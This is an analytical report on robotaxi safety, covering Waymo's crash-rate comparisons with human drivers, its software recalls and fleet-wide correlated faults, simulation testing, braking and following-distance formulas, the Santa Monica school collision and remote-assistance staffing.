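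The average human driver is the right benchmark for measuring how robotaxis change safety on today's roads. One objection is that this average is too easy to beat, because it includes people who are drunk, distracted or speeding. It does not show how robotaxis compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its tests before release, but nobody records how many miles real people drive while sober and attentive, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment safe.

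Professional drivers might be a more natural comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared self-driving cars with Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and found that self-driving cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as human drivers. The study had only about one million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo argues that public data on ride-hail crashes are still too limited for a comparison across many outcomes.

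Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven relatively few miles. It also does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night. Waymo's record includes no significant driving in snow.

Empty cars complicate the injury figures because a robotaxi often drives to its next pickup with nobody inside, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least one person who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes across all companies that report to the federal government and found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often driverless and human crashes caused injuries. Empty cars affect the severity of crashes more than their number. The airbag results are a good check on the injury figures because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

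Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, including many that its cars could hardly have prevented. Among rear-end crashes above an objective severity threshold, Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about one-eighth as often as they were hit from behind. Human drivers hit and are hit equally often. Harsh braking could improve this ratio for a driverless car by causing more people to hit it from behind, but in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven ones. That result is uncertain because it rests on only 13 crashes.

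Combining all the miles also hides changes in the software. Each release can alter how the car drives, so a six-year record is only indirect evidence about the current version. Waymo replies that separating the releases would leave too few crashes to analyze, and that researchers routinely group different versions of a safety technology.

Insurers face this problem when they set prices. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each release as a change in the risk that an insurer covers. Its model estimates how much weight, from 0 to 1, to give a city's own Waymo crashes, and the rest goes to the wider record. The weights ranged from only 0.12 to 0.46, even with 116 million miles across four cities, and a new city would have no record of its own.

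### Who checked the numbers

Waymo employees wrote much of this research, including the 56.7-million-mile study, which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Anyone can download the data behind the company's latest figures. But companies do not have to publish how far their cars drive, so outside researchers still depend on the mileage Waymo reports.

The IIHS study is the strongest outside check. It reviewed company descriptions of 736 crashes and counted those it judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It identified 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, and calculated a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure was based on only two crashes.

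This method depends on how well the companies described their crashes. Jang used a language model to classify similar reports and found that at least 18% of the descriptions of airbag crashes never mentioned the airbag. The IIHS team checked a separate field for airbags but could have missed other serious crashes. About 16% of the crashes the team judged too minor to report had involved the police. If the same share of Waymo's excluded driverless crashes should have counted, the company's crash rate would rise from 1.28 to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate of 4.06.

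Insurance claims avoid this problem because they do not depend on police reports or a researcher's reading of a narrative. Jang summarizes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles and found nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. The claim rates were 88% and 92% lower, respectively, than for human drivers in the same areas, and 86% and 90% lower than for people driving recent car models. Because Waymo took part, the study was not fully independent, but it used a different kind of evidence and reached a similar result.

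Nobody can do the same calculations for most other operators because, according to Teoh and colleagues, they release very limited mileage figures or none. The IIHS team identified ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox cars, for example, but could not calculate a crash rate without knowing how far the cars had driven. Tesla and Baidu have announced total mileages, but these are not a sound basis for a rate because they may include supervised driving. Most of the evidence that robotaxis are safer than human drivers therefore concerns Waymo.

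### How a safe average can hide a defect

Waymo's cars could fail repeatedly at freeway closures without weakening its strong safety record, because the published comparison measures crashes and excludes freeways. Even if it had included freeways, the autumn incidents would not have raised the crash rate unless they involved a collision.

A more harmful defect could also leave the average almost unchanged. Suppose cars entered a closed lane once every 2 million miles, and one entry in 20 injured somebody. That would cause one injury crash every 40 million miles, raising Waymo's overall rate from 0.67 to about 0.70 injury crashes per million miles. The reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%.

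The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Fewer crashes at intersections benefit pedestrians and other drivers across a city, while a car that drives into a closed lane endangers the road crew working there. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes an argument comparing robotaxis to a new cancer drug. If patients die in a trial, the drug company cannot avoid the rules by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both this argument and the opposing one, based on overall safety, compelling.

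The analogy is persuasive when a company knows about a specific fault and can correct it or avoid the conditions that trigger it. It is a weaker argument for withdrawing the whole service, because many people would then travel in cars that crash more often.

In the 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues at Waymo warn that overall rates can miss poor performance in particular situations, so the company also assesses individual events. For freeway closures, the relevant figure is failures per closure. By the formula used for deaths, showing that cars wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures would take about 3,000 closures in a row without a failure.

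## Rare situations and faults shared by a whole fleet

An operator can count failures per closure because it already knows that closures cause trouble. It is much harder to prepare for situations so rare that a long test program may never include one, even though a large fleet will encounter them.

### How rare events escape testing

Suppose a type of situation arises once every 10 million miles on average. In 5 million miles of testing, the expected number of encounters is 0.5, so the chance of having none is e^(−0.5), or 61%. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would encounter it about every two and a half weeks. That mileage is realistic for a large operator. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in late 2025, when the fleet was roughly two-thirds of its present size.

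More testing helps, but slowly. Engineers would need to test for about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering the situation even once, and a single encounter might not expose the fault, because the car could happen to handle it well.

The long tail also contains many kinds of rare event, so many remain after engineers fix the ones they know about. If 1,000 kinds of situation each arose once in 10 million miles, and another 10,000 kinds each arose once in 100 million, engineers would meet about 390 of the more common kinds and fewer than 500 of the rarer ones in 5 million test miles. If they fixed those perfectly, a car would still meet an unfamiliar kind about every 6,400 miles. After 50 million test miles, they would have met nearly all of the more common kinds but only about 3,900 of the rarer ones, and a car would meet an unfamiliar kind about every 16,300 miles. Ten times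 as much testing would make unfamiliar situations only about two and a half times less frequent. Engineers call this the "march of nines," because each extra nine of reliability takes so much work.

Most unfamiliar situations do no harm. A person can steer around a sofa in the road without ever having seen one there, and a well-trained automated driving system (ADS) can also handle many situations it hasn't seen before. The dangerous ones are those it handles badly, and nobody has a list of them.

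The engineering standard ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that engineers test known hazards directly but have to search for unknown ones. It adds that even a careful description of an operational design domain (ODD) may leave out situations that can occur within it.

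Waymo's recalls fit this pattern. In *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Parks counts six by mid-2026, each involving something different: a towed vehicle, a utility pole, chains and gates, school buses, floodwater and freeway construction.

### What went wrong in Waymo's cars

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards while driving straight along a center turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right, where the front left corner of a Waymo approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

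The ADS had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, according to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). A towed vehicle usually follows the one in front, but this pickup was being towed backward with its front wheels turned to one side, which held it at a constant angle. The ADS may have expected the pickup to swing into line and clear the lane, though Waymo left the filing's entry for the cause blank. Waymo began updating the software nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected cars by January 12. Another self-driving car made a related mistake in 2023, when it failed to recognize one part of an articulated bus and ran into it, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024).

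Chains and gates caused trouble for much longer. Waymo's cars had 16 reported collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, but no one was injured. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, concerned that the cars were hitting "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would avoid, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

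In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions either to how the ADS had detected the barrier or to how it had responded, but did not say how many had each cause. Detection is a plausible weak point because a chain is thin and has open space above and below it. But a car that detects a chain can still hit it if the ADS treats it as harmless.

Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on it when NHTSA intervened. It released the decisive update in November 2024 and had finished installing it on 1,212 cars by December 26. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, not that it eliminated them.

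A collision with a utility pole shows how several ordinary conditions can combine into a rare one. In May 2024 an empty Waymo was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden pole. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) that four things had to be true for this to happen:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface where cars could drive.
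- The ADS had given the pole a low "damage score," apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood nearby that the ADS would have avoided.

The car might not have crashed if there had been a trash can beside the pole, so a tester could put a pole in front of the car many times without finding the fault. Waymo added two separate protections by changing the software to respond better to poles and adding the missing road edges to its maps. All 672 cars had both by June 6, 16 days after the crash.

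The flood recall concerned what the ADS did after it detected the danger. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road in San Antonio. The ADS detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car but kept driving. The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Waymo again gave no cause in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), but it described the defect as limited to higher-speed roads. The ADS may have given too much weight to the risk of stopping in fast traffic. It may also have been unable to judge the water's depth, since cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface of muddy water. In either case, slowing down was a poor compromise. It is sensible for a puddle, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control.

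Waymo's restriction on driving where such floods were likely took effect the same day. In May, floodwater in Atlanta still stopped several of its cars, and one needed recovery, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo then paused its Atlanta service. The restriction may not have applied there if the cars were on slower streets. It also works only if Waymo knows in time which roads will flood, and flash floods develop quickly.

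### One fault in every car

The collisions with the towed pickup were a small example of correlated failure, in which the same fault appears in many units at once because they share software or a dependency. If one Waymo misjudged the pickup, the others on that road were likely to do the same, whereas one human driver's mistake would have revealed little about how the next driver would act. The same thing happened when several cars drove into one freeway closure. A shared dependency can cause correlated failure without any software fault, as when a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stuck at the same time.

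The same average number of failures can be much more dangerous when the failures are correlated. Suppose 100 vehicles approach a flooded road, and drivers enter such floods 5% of the time. If each person judges the water independently, about five vehicles will enter it, and there is almost no chance that 20 will. If one program controls all 100 vehicles and treats the flood identically each time, there may be a 5% chance that every vehicle drives in and a 95% chance that none does. The expected number is still five, but rescue crews could cope with five stranded vehicles far more easily than with 100.

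Real traffic falls between these extremes. Robotaxis with identical software approach a hazard at different times, speeds and angles, so some may avoid it when others don't. Human errors are partly correlated too, because fog affects everyone on a road and people follow the car ahead into floodwater. But a software release can give a whole fleet a new fault overnight, which no single change can do to all human drivers.

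Waymo's school-bus recall is the clearest case. Waymo had designed its ADS not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do next. As a result, a car stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The rule against blocking buses had not caused this behavior before, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), so engineers reviewing either feature separately could easily have missed the danger.

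Waymo rolls out software gradually, which should limit the damage from a bad release. But a few cars driving for a few weeks may not encounter a rare situation, as with any small test. In this case, the first known failure came on September 22, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. The fleet then drove roughly 13 million miles, at about two million a week, before Waymo began installing a fix on November 5. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions.

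Shared software also lets one correction reach every car. Waymo's filings show how long that took:

| Fault | Cars recalled | First known event | Fix or limit in every car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 444 | December 11, 2023 | 32 days later |
| Utility pole | 672 | May 21, 2024 | 16 days later |
| Chains and gates | 1,212 | December 4, 2022 | About 25 months later |
| School buses | 3,067 | September 22, 2025 | 56 days later |
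| Flooded roads | 3,791 | April 20, 2026 | Same day, by limiting where cars drove |

Nobody could retrain 3,067 human drivers in 56 days. But the fleet has grown more than eightfold since the first of these recalls, so each day of delay now exposes many more people to a shared fault. A fast update is also less useful if it does not work. Waymo believed that its fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had updated its software.

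*US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents in NHTSA's inquiry into that update happened after Waymo reported finishing it. The update may have only partly fixed the original fault, or another fault may produce the same behavior. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, though a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation.

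### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation lets engineers study rare events without waiting for them to happen. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source traffic simulator that reproduces ordinary driving from recorded data, then adds dangerous events. For each error by a moving road user, designers set a trigger, a behavior and a probability. They might specify that a driver who comes within 20 meters of a vehicle moving at least 5 meters per second slower will sometimes fail to brake. The simulator can also close lanes or block whole roads, and the simulated traffic reacts.

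A learning algorithm then makes these events more frequent at the moments when they are most likely to reveal a weakness. Sun and colleagues report that this speeds up estimates of the crash rate by 1,000 to 100,000 times. Even at the low end, 5 million simulated miles could give as good an estimate as 5 billion real ones, but only for the kinds of event that the simulator can produce. It might produce a million careless drivers but never a pickup moving backwards at an angle.

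The data used to set the probabilities can also cause a simulation to miss failures. TeraSim matches its accident rates to real crash statistics, which mostly record crashes by human drivers. People seldom hit a chain in plain view, so such crashes would carry little weight in those statistics. Robotaxis can fail at tasks that people find easy, and human crash records are least likely to include those failures.

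Engineers also have to decide what counts as a failure. If a simulated flood changed how the road looked but not how the car handled, a car that slowed and drove through the water would pass the test.

Language models can widen the search because they draw on descriptions of far more situations than one engineering team could list. Hodge and colleagues built a system in which one model writes scenarios that arrange obstacles, waypoints and goals, and another criticizes them before they run in simulation. If a scenario exposes a weakness, the system generates variations on that scenario; otherwise, it tries something new. The team reports that this found more hazards than the baseline methods it tested.

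Variations are especially useful after a real failure. Engineers could take one recorded collision with a towed pickup, generate thousands of versions with different angles, speeds and vehicles, and check whether an update had fixed the general problem or only the recorded case.

Scenarios involving unknown hazards are harder to generate. Hodge and colleagues give their models the system's requirements and a description of its environment to keep the scenarios realistic, so anything missing from those documents can also be missing from the tests. The criticism step may also discard scenarios that look implausible. Before December 2023, a reviewer might well have rejected a scenario in which a pickup traveled backwards and sideways behind a tow truck that was driving straight ahead in a turning lane.

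## How cautious or assertive a driverless car should be

Even a thoroughly tested robotaxi will often be unable to identify what is ahead of it with certainty. A dark shape in the lane may be a plastic bag or a lump of metal, and the ADS has to act before it can distinguish them. It may brake unnecessarily or hit something dangerous. Better sensing makes both mistakes rarer, but with any given sensors, engineers can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

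### When to brake

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, C_false the cost of braking needlessly, and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. Braking is a mistake only if there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Driving on has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a needless hard stop on a quiet street does 1 unit of harm and hitting a person does 1,000. The car should then brake hard whenever the chance that a shape is a person exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore brake hard for a shape with a 1 in 500 chance of being a person, even though 499 of every 500 such stops will be needless.

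On a freeway with a truck close behind, a needless hard stop might cause 50 units of harm, while hitting a piece of debris might cause 200. The threshold for braking rises to 50/250, or 20%. If the chance of a real hazard is 1%, the car should therefore brake on the street but keep going on the freeway.

The formula works only if its inputs are accurate. If the ADS confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a bag, *p* will be far too low and no sensible threshold will help. The harm the formula assigns to each error is also partly a moral judgment, because passengers and following drivers bear most of the harm from a needless stop, while the pedestrian bears the harm from a missed one. Before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber had programmed the cars to hold back hard braking to avoid false alarms.

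A car can also slow down a little, which is worth doing at much lower probabilities. If slowing slightly had a downside of 0.02 units and halved the harm of hitting someone, it would be worth doing whenever *p* exceeded 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000.

### What a needless stop costs

A driverless car that brakes sharply for nothing may be hit from behind. If stopping were harmless, it would be best for the car to brake even when a hazard was very unlikely.

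Stopping in a lane is most dangerous at freeway speeds. At about 3 a.m. on October 31, 2025, a pickup ran into the back of a Tesla Model 3 stopped in a freeway lane in Mesa, Arizona, and the Tesla's driver died. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla listed the driver-assistance system as engaged, the weather as clear and the car's speed as zero. The car was not a robotaxi, and the report does not establish that the system caused the stop, but any car that stops in a freeway lane can be hit this way.

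On city streets, the more common problem is blocked traffic. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025). It is reasonable for one car to be cautious at a dark signal, but much less so for hundreds of cars at once. Blocked lanes can also delay ambulances and fire engines. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department logged dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its crews' way.

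### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Engineers at Mobileye, an Intel company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tried to define the limit explicitly. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed "responsibility-sensitive safety," a set of mathematical rules for when a car must give way or brake. The rules aim to ensure that the car never causes a crash and that it compensates for other people's reasonable mistakes. They cannot guarantee that it will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on a freeway cannot stop surrounding cars from hitting it.

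The simplest rule covers following another car. The minimum safe gap is

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car needs to stop.

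Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second (45 miles per hour), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 meters per second squared. The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 meters, or about 72 feet. If the gap gets shorter, the rear car must start braking within half a second and keep braking until the gap is safe again.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the one in front if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the same result in theorem-proving software.

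The proof does not specify a value for *B*. To be safe however hard the car ahead brakes, a driverless car would have to assume that car could stop instantly. That removes the last term and increases the gap to 47 meters, which other drivers would keep filling on a busy road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, since they determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the model's distinction between assertive and aggressive driving also depends on what a particular society accepts.

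The rules therefore replace the estimate of *p* with a list of assumptions. The car must prepare for anything the assumptions allow, however unlikely, and may ignore anything they exclude. This makes its behavior much easier to check, but a badly chosen assumption can exclude a real danger. In one of the paper's examples, the driverless car may assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run out, because otherwise it would have to crawl past every parked vehicle. But the paper allows the assumptions to vary by location, so a regulator could require more caution outside a school.

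### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has published no comparable set of values, so outsiders mostly learn about its tuning from how the cars behave. For years, people in San Francisco usually complained that the cars were too hesitant. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that would let everyone else go first at a stop sign. One regular passenger avoided taking them downtown after spending several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it.

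By mid-2025 the cars were driving more assertively. SFist (2025), summarizing a San Francisco Chronicle report, describes them starting to roll at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. That autumn, witnesses told Bindley about quick lane changes in a tunnel and a car that left a four-way stop at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn, but California law did not yet let them cite a car with no driver.

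Waymo confirmed that it made the change deliberately. Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" and could not have expanded in San Francisco otherwise. He said that timid cars disrupt traffic and that traffic rules sometimes conflict. For example, drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either, so a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross the line to get around it.

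Another Waymo manager, David Margines, argued that assertive cars are safer because other drivers can predict what they will do. He said company data showed the change had made Waymo's cars safer, according to SFist, which had not seen the data. The argument is plausible for rear-end crashes, since a following driver is less likely to be surprised by a car that moves off normally. But Waymo's combined crash record doesn't isolate the effect of this change.

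Who gains from the change also matters. Riders arrive sooner and drivers behind them wait less, but pedestrians have less room for error. One pedestrian told Bindley he was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had cleared its front end.

The earlier cars were not cautious about everything, either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarizes a Washington Post journalist's account of more than a dozen occasions when Waymos drove past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. A car can be too cautious around a delivery truck and too assertive at a crosswalk, because each situation has its own consequences and its own threshold for proceeding. The fault behind the school-bus recall also made cars too assertive in a particular situation.

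### Tesla's rolling stops and driving profiles

In October 2020, Tesla gave some users of its Full Self-Driving driver-assistance software a "rolling stop" function, which let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) lists the conditions. The driver had to have turned the function on, and the car had to be approaching the intersection at below 5.6 miles per hour. Every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The car also needed good visibility and must have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

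Many human drivers make the same calculation at an empty intersection, but the system could only check for people it had detected. A full stop gives the car, and the person supervising it, more time to notice someone the system has missed. Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on January 20 to disable the function in 53,822 cars. It knew of no crashes or injuries, so the reason for the recall was the added risk.

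In October 2025 Tesla reintroduced a driving profile called "Mad Max," which it described in its release notes as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" profile. Within a day, users had posted videos of cars driving more than 15 miles per hour over the limit and rolling through stop signs, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025).

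NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its "Mad Max" driver assistance mode. Earlier that month, the agency had begun investigating 2.9 million Teslas because of 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes. NHTSA says the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law (Shepardson, 2025, *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*).

A robotaxi has no driver to answer for its speed, so the operator has to. In September 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for allegedly exceeding the limit in active school zones, and linked to three videos. The agency began evaluating the petition on October 9, according to NHTSA (2026). It has no reports of related crashes or injuries, and opening an evaluation does not mean it accepts the claim.

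### The Santa Monica collision

Speed near a school was also the main issue after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the best account so far, draws on video from the car and a school security camera.

The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. The empty car turned left and drove past a line of five vehicles waiting in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle, went around its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, traveling at 17 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the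 side of the road.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the automated driving system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed the car to under 6 miles per hour by the time it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14. The difference matters because a car moving at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the kinetic energy of one moving at 6.

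Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in self-driving safety, thinks this is the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that Waymo's model starts when the child becomes visible, whereas a careful driver would have slowed down before that. NHTSA noted that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A child running out is an ordinary risk at drop-off time, and Koopman adds that the car could arguably have avoided the school altogether. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also reports his point that young drivers react faster than old ones but have much worse safety records.

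The reported speeds support Koopman. Over a given distance, equally hard braking removes the same amount from the square of a car's speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour removes 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over that distance would stop a car going up to √253, or 15.9, miles per hour. A car that started braking at the same spot from 15 miles per hour would have stopped just short of the girl. Fifteen was the limit in the school zone that had ended about 40 feet, or roughly two seconds' drive, before the crash site. This is a rough estimate, since the reported speeds are approximate and the girl was moving too.

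Slowing down would also have delayed the car very little. Driving a 500-foot block at 15 miles per hour instead of 17 takes less than three seconds longer, and even 10 miles per hour adds only about 14 seconds. Even a tiny chance of a child stepping out justifies a delay that short, and the chance beside a line of cars at a school was surely higher than that.

Waymo could reply that its car was 8 miles per hour below the limit. The car may have been driving cautiously, or it may still have been accelerating after its turn. Koopman's standard is also harder to apply than Waymo's, because nobody has measured how fast careful drivers pass that school at drop-off. Both sides may be right, since the ADS probably reacted better than a person would have but was probably driving too fast for the street.

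NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on January 28, covering an estimated 3,067 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. It is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school (NHTSA, 2026). It is also examining how the ADS is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to posted speed limits and what it did after the impact. The NTSB's preliminary account, published on March 3, does not name a probable cause. The NTSB intends to recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. Neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026.

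## Remote staff as the human fallback

The worker in Michigan who called 911 after the Santa Monica collision belonged to a small team. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 people on duty at any time to help a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). A team that size can cope if few cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent more requests for help than the team could promptly answer.

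### One request

Seven companies, including Aurora (2026), described their remote assistance in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating it. The car normally sends the request for help. Waymo's cars do this when a situation is ambiguous, even if the automated driving system could confidently proceed. Software then passes the request to an available worker with the right certification. Some requests only require the worker to check whether the cabin is clean, while others require a path around an obstacle.

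Motional, which operates robotaxis in Las Vegas, gave Markey the clearest example. In it, a car finds its pickup area blocked, stops, and sends a remote worker a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The worker can look through the car's exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see into the cabin. The worker can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The ADS checks its surroundings again before moving and stays put if something is in the way. In a Waymo example, the car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking the path a worker had suggested.

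If no remote worker answers, the vehicle should handle the situation on its own. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests for help before a worker replies. An Aurora truck would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. If remote staff cannot help a Motional car, it stays stopped, and the company may send someone to it.

Two of the companies also have a limited form of remote driving. Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort and drive at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a high-speed lane and onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

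### What operators disclose

The table combines the letters with follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the time in milliseconds that a message takes to travel one way between car and worker.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 for US staff, 250 for staff abroad |
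| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100–140, and 500 at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 from car to worker, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not given |

Waymo's use of staff abroad came out at a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026, when its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Markey that some worked in the Philippines (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The Blaze reports that Peña could not say how many. In a letter dated February 17, Waymo put the share at about half. These workers need a Philippine driver's license and receive training in local US road rules. A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

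Markey's office objects that a foreign license doesn't show that a worker knows American traffic law, and that distance slows communication. The first objection has some merit when a worker has to interpret a sign or signal, although the California State Assembly says California accepts foreign licenses for this work. The second is weak because an extra tenth of a second each way hardly matters when a worker is answering a question.

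All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars get help. Waymo said requests per mile had fallen materially but called the numbers a trade secret. Motional gave no rate but said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026.

Cruise disclosed more in November 2023, after the New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The company confirmed that its cars requested help every four to five miles and were in a remote session 2% to 4% of the time. It had one remote worker for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Cruise added that its cars often requested help before they were certain they would need it, so the figures overstate how often a car was stuck.

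### How many workers a fleet needs

The average number of busy workers is

busy workers = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

If 1,000 cars each send one help request an hour, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds, about 8 workers will be busy on average. If each car sends 12 requests an hour, the average rises to 100 workers.

Cruise's figures imply that 20 to 40 remote workers were busy for every 1,000 cars, and its staffing ratio would have supplied 50 to 67. Its workers were therefore busy 30% to 80% of the time on average, which left some spare capacity for a busier hour but not for a fivefold surge in requests for help.

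Waymo withholds how often its cars need remote help, and its other figures give only a loose upper limit. With 70 workers on duty around the clock and 4 million miles driven a week, each worker covers about 340 miles of driving an hour. At 30 seconds per request, workers who never paused could answer one request every 2.8 miles. That limit is too high to show whether Waymo's cars need help less often than Cruise's did.

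The formula also shows what happens when one event makes every car need help. Suppose an operator with 1,000 cars employs 20 workers, more than twice as many as an ordinary hour requires. Then something happens, and each car has to stop and request help after every five minutes of driving. Twenty workers can answer 40 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only once every 25 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for 20, so about 800 of the 1,000 cars are stationary at any moment.

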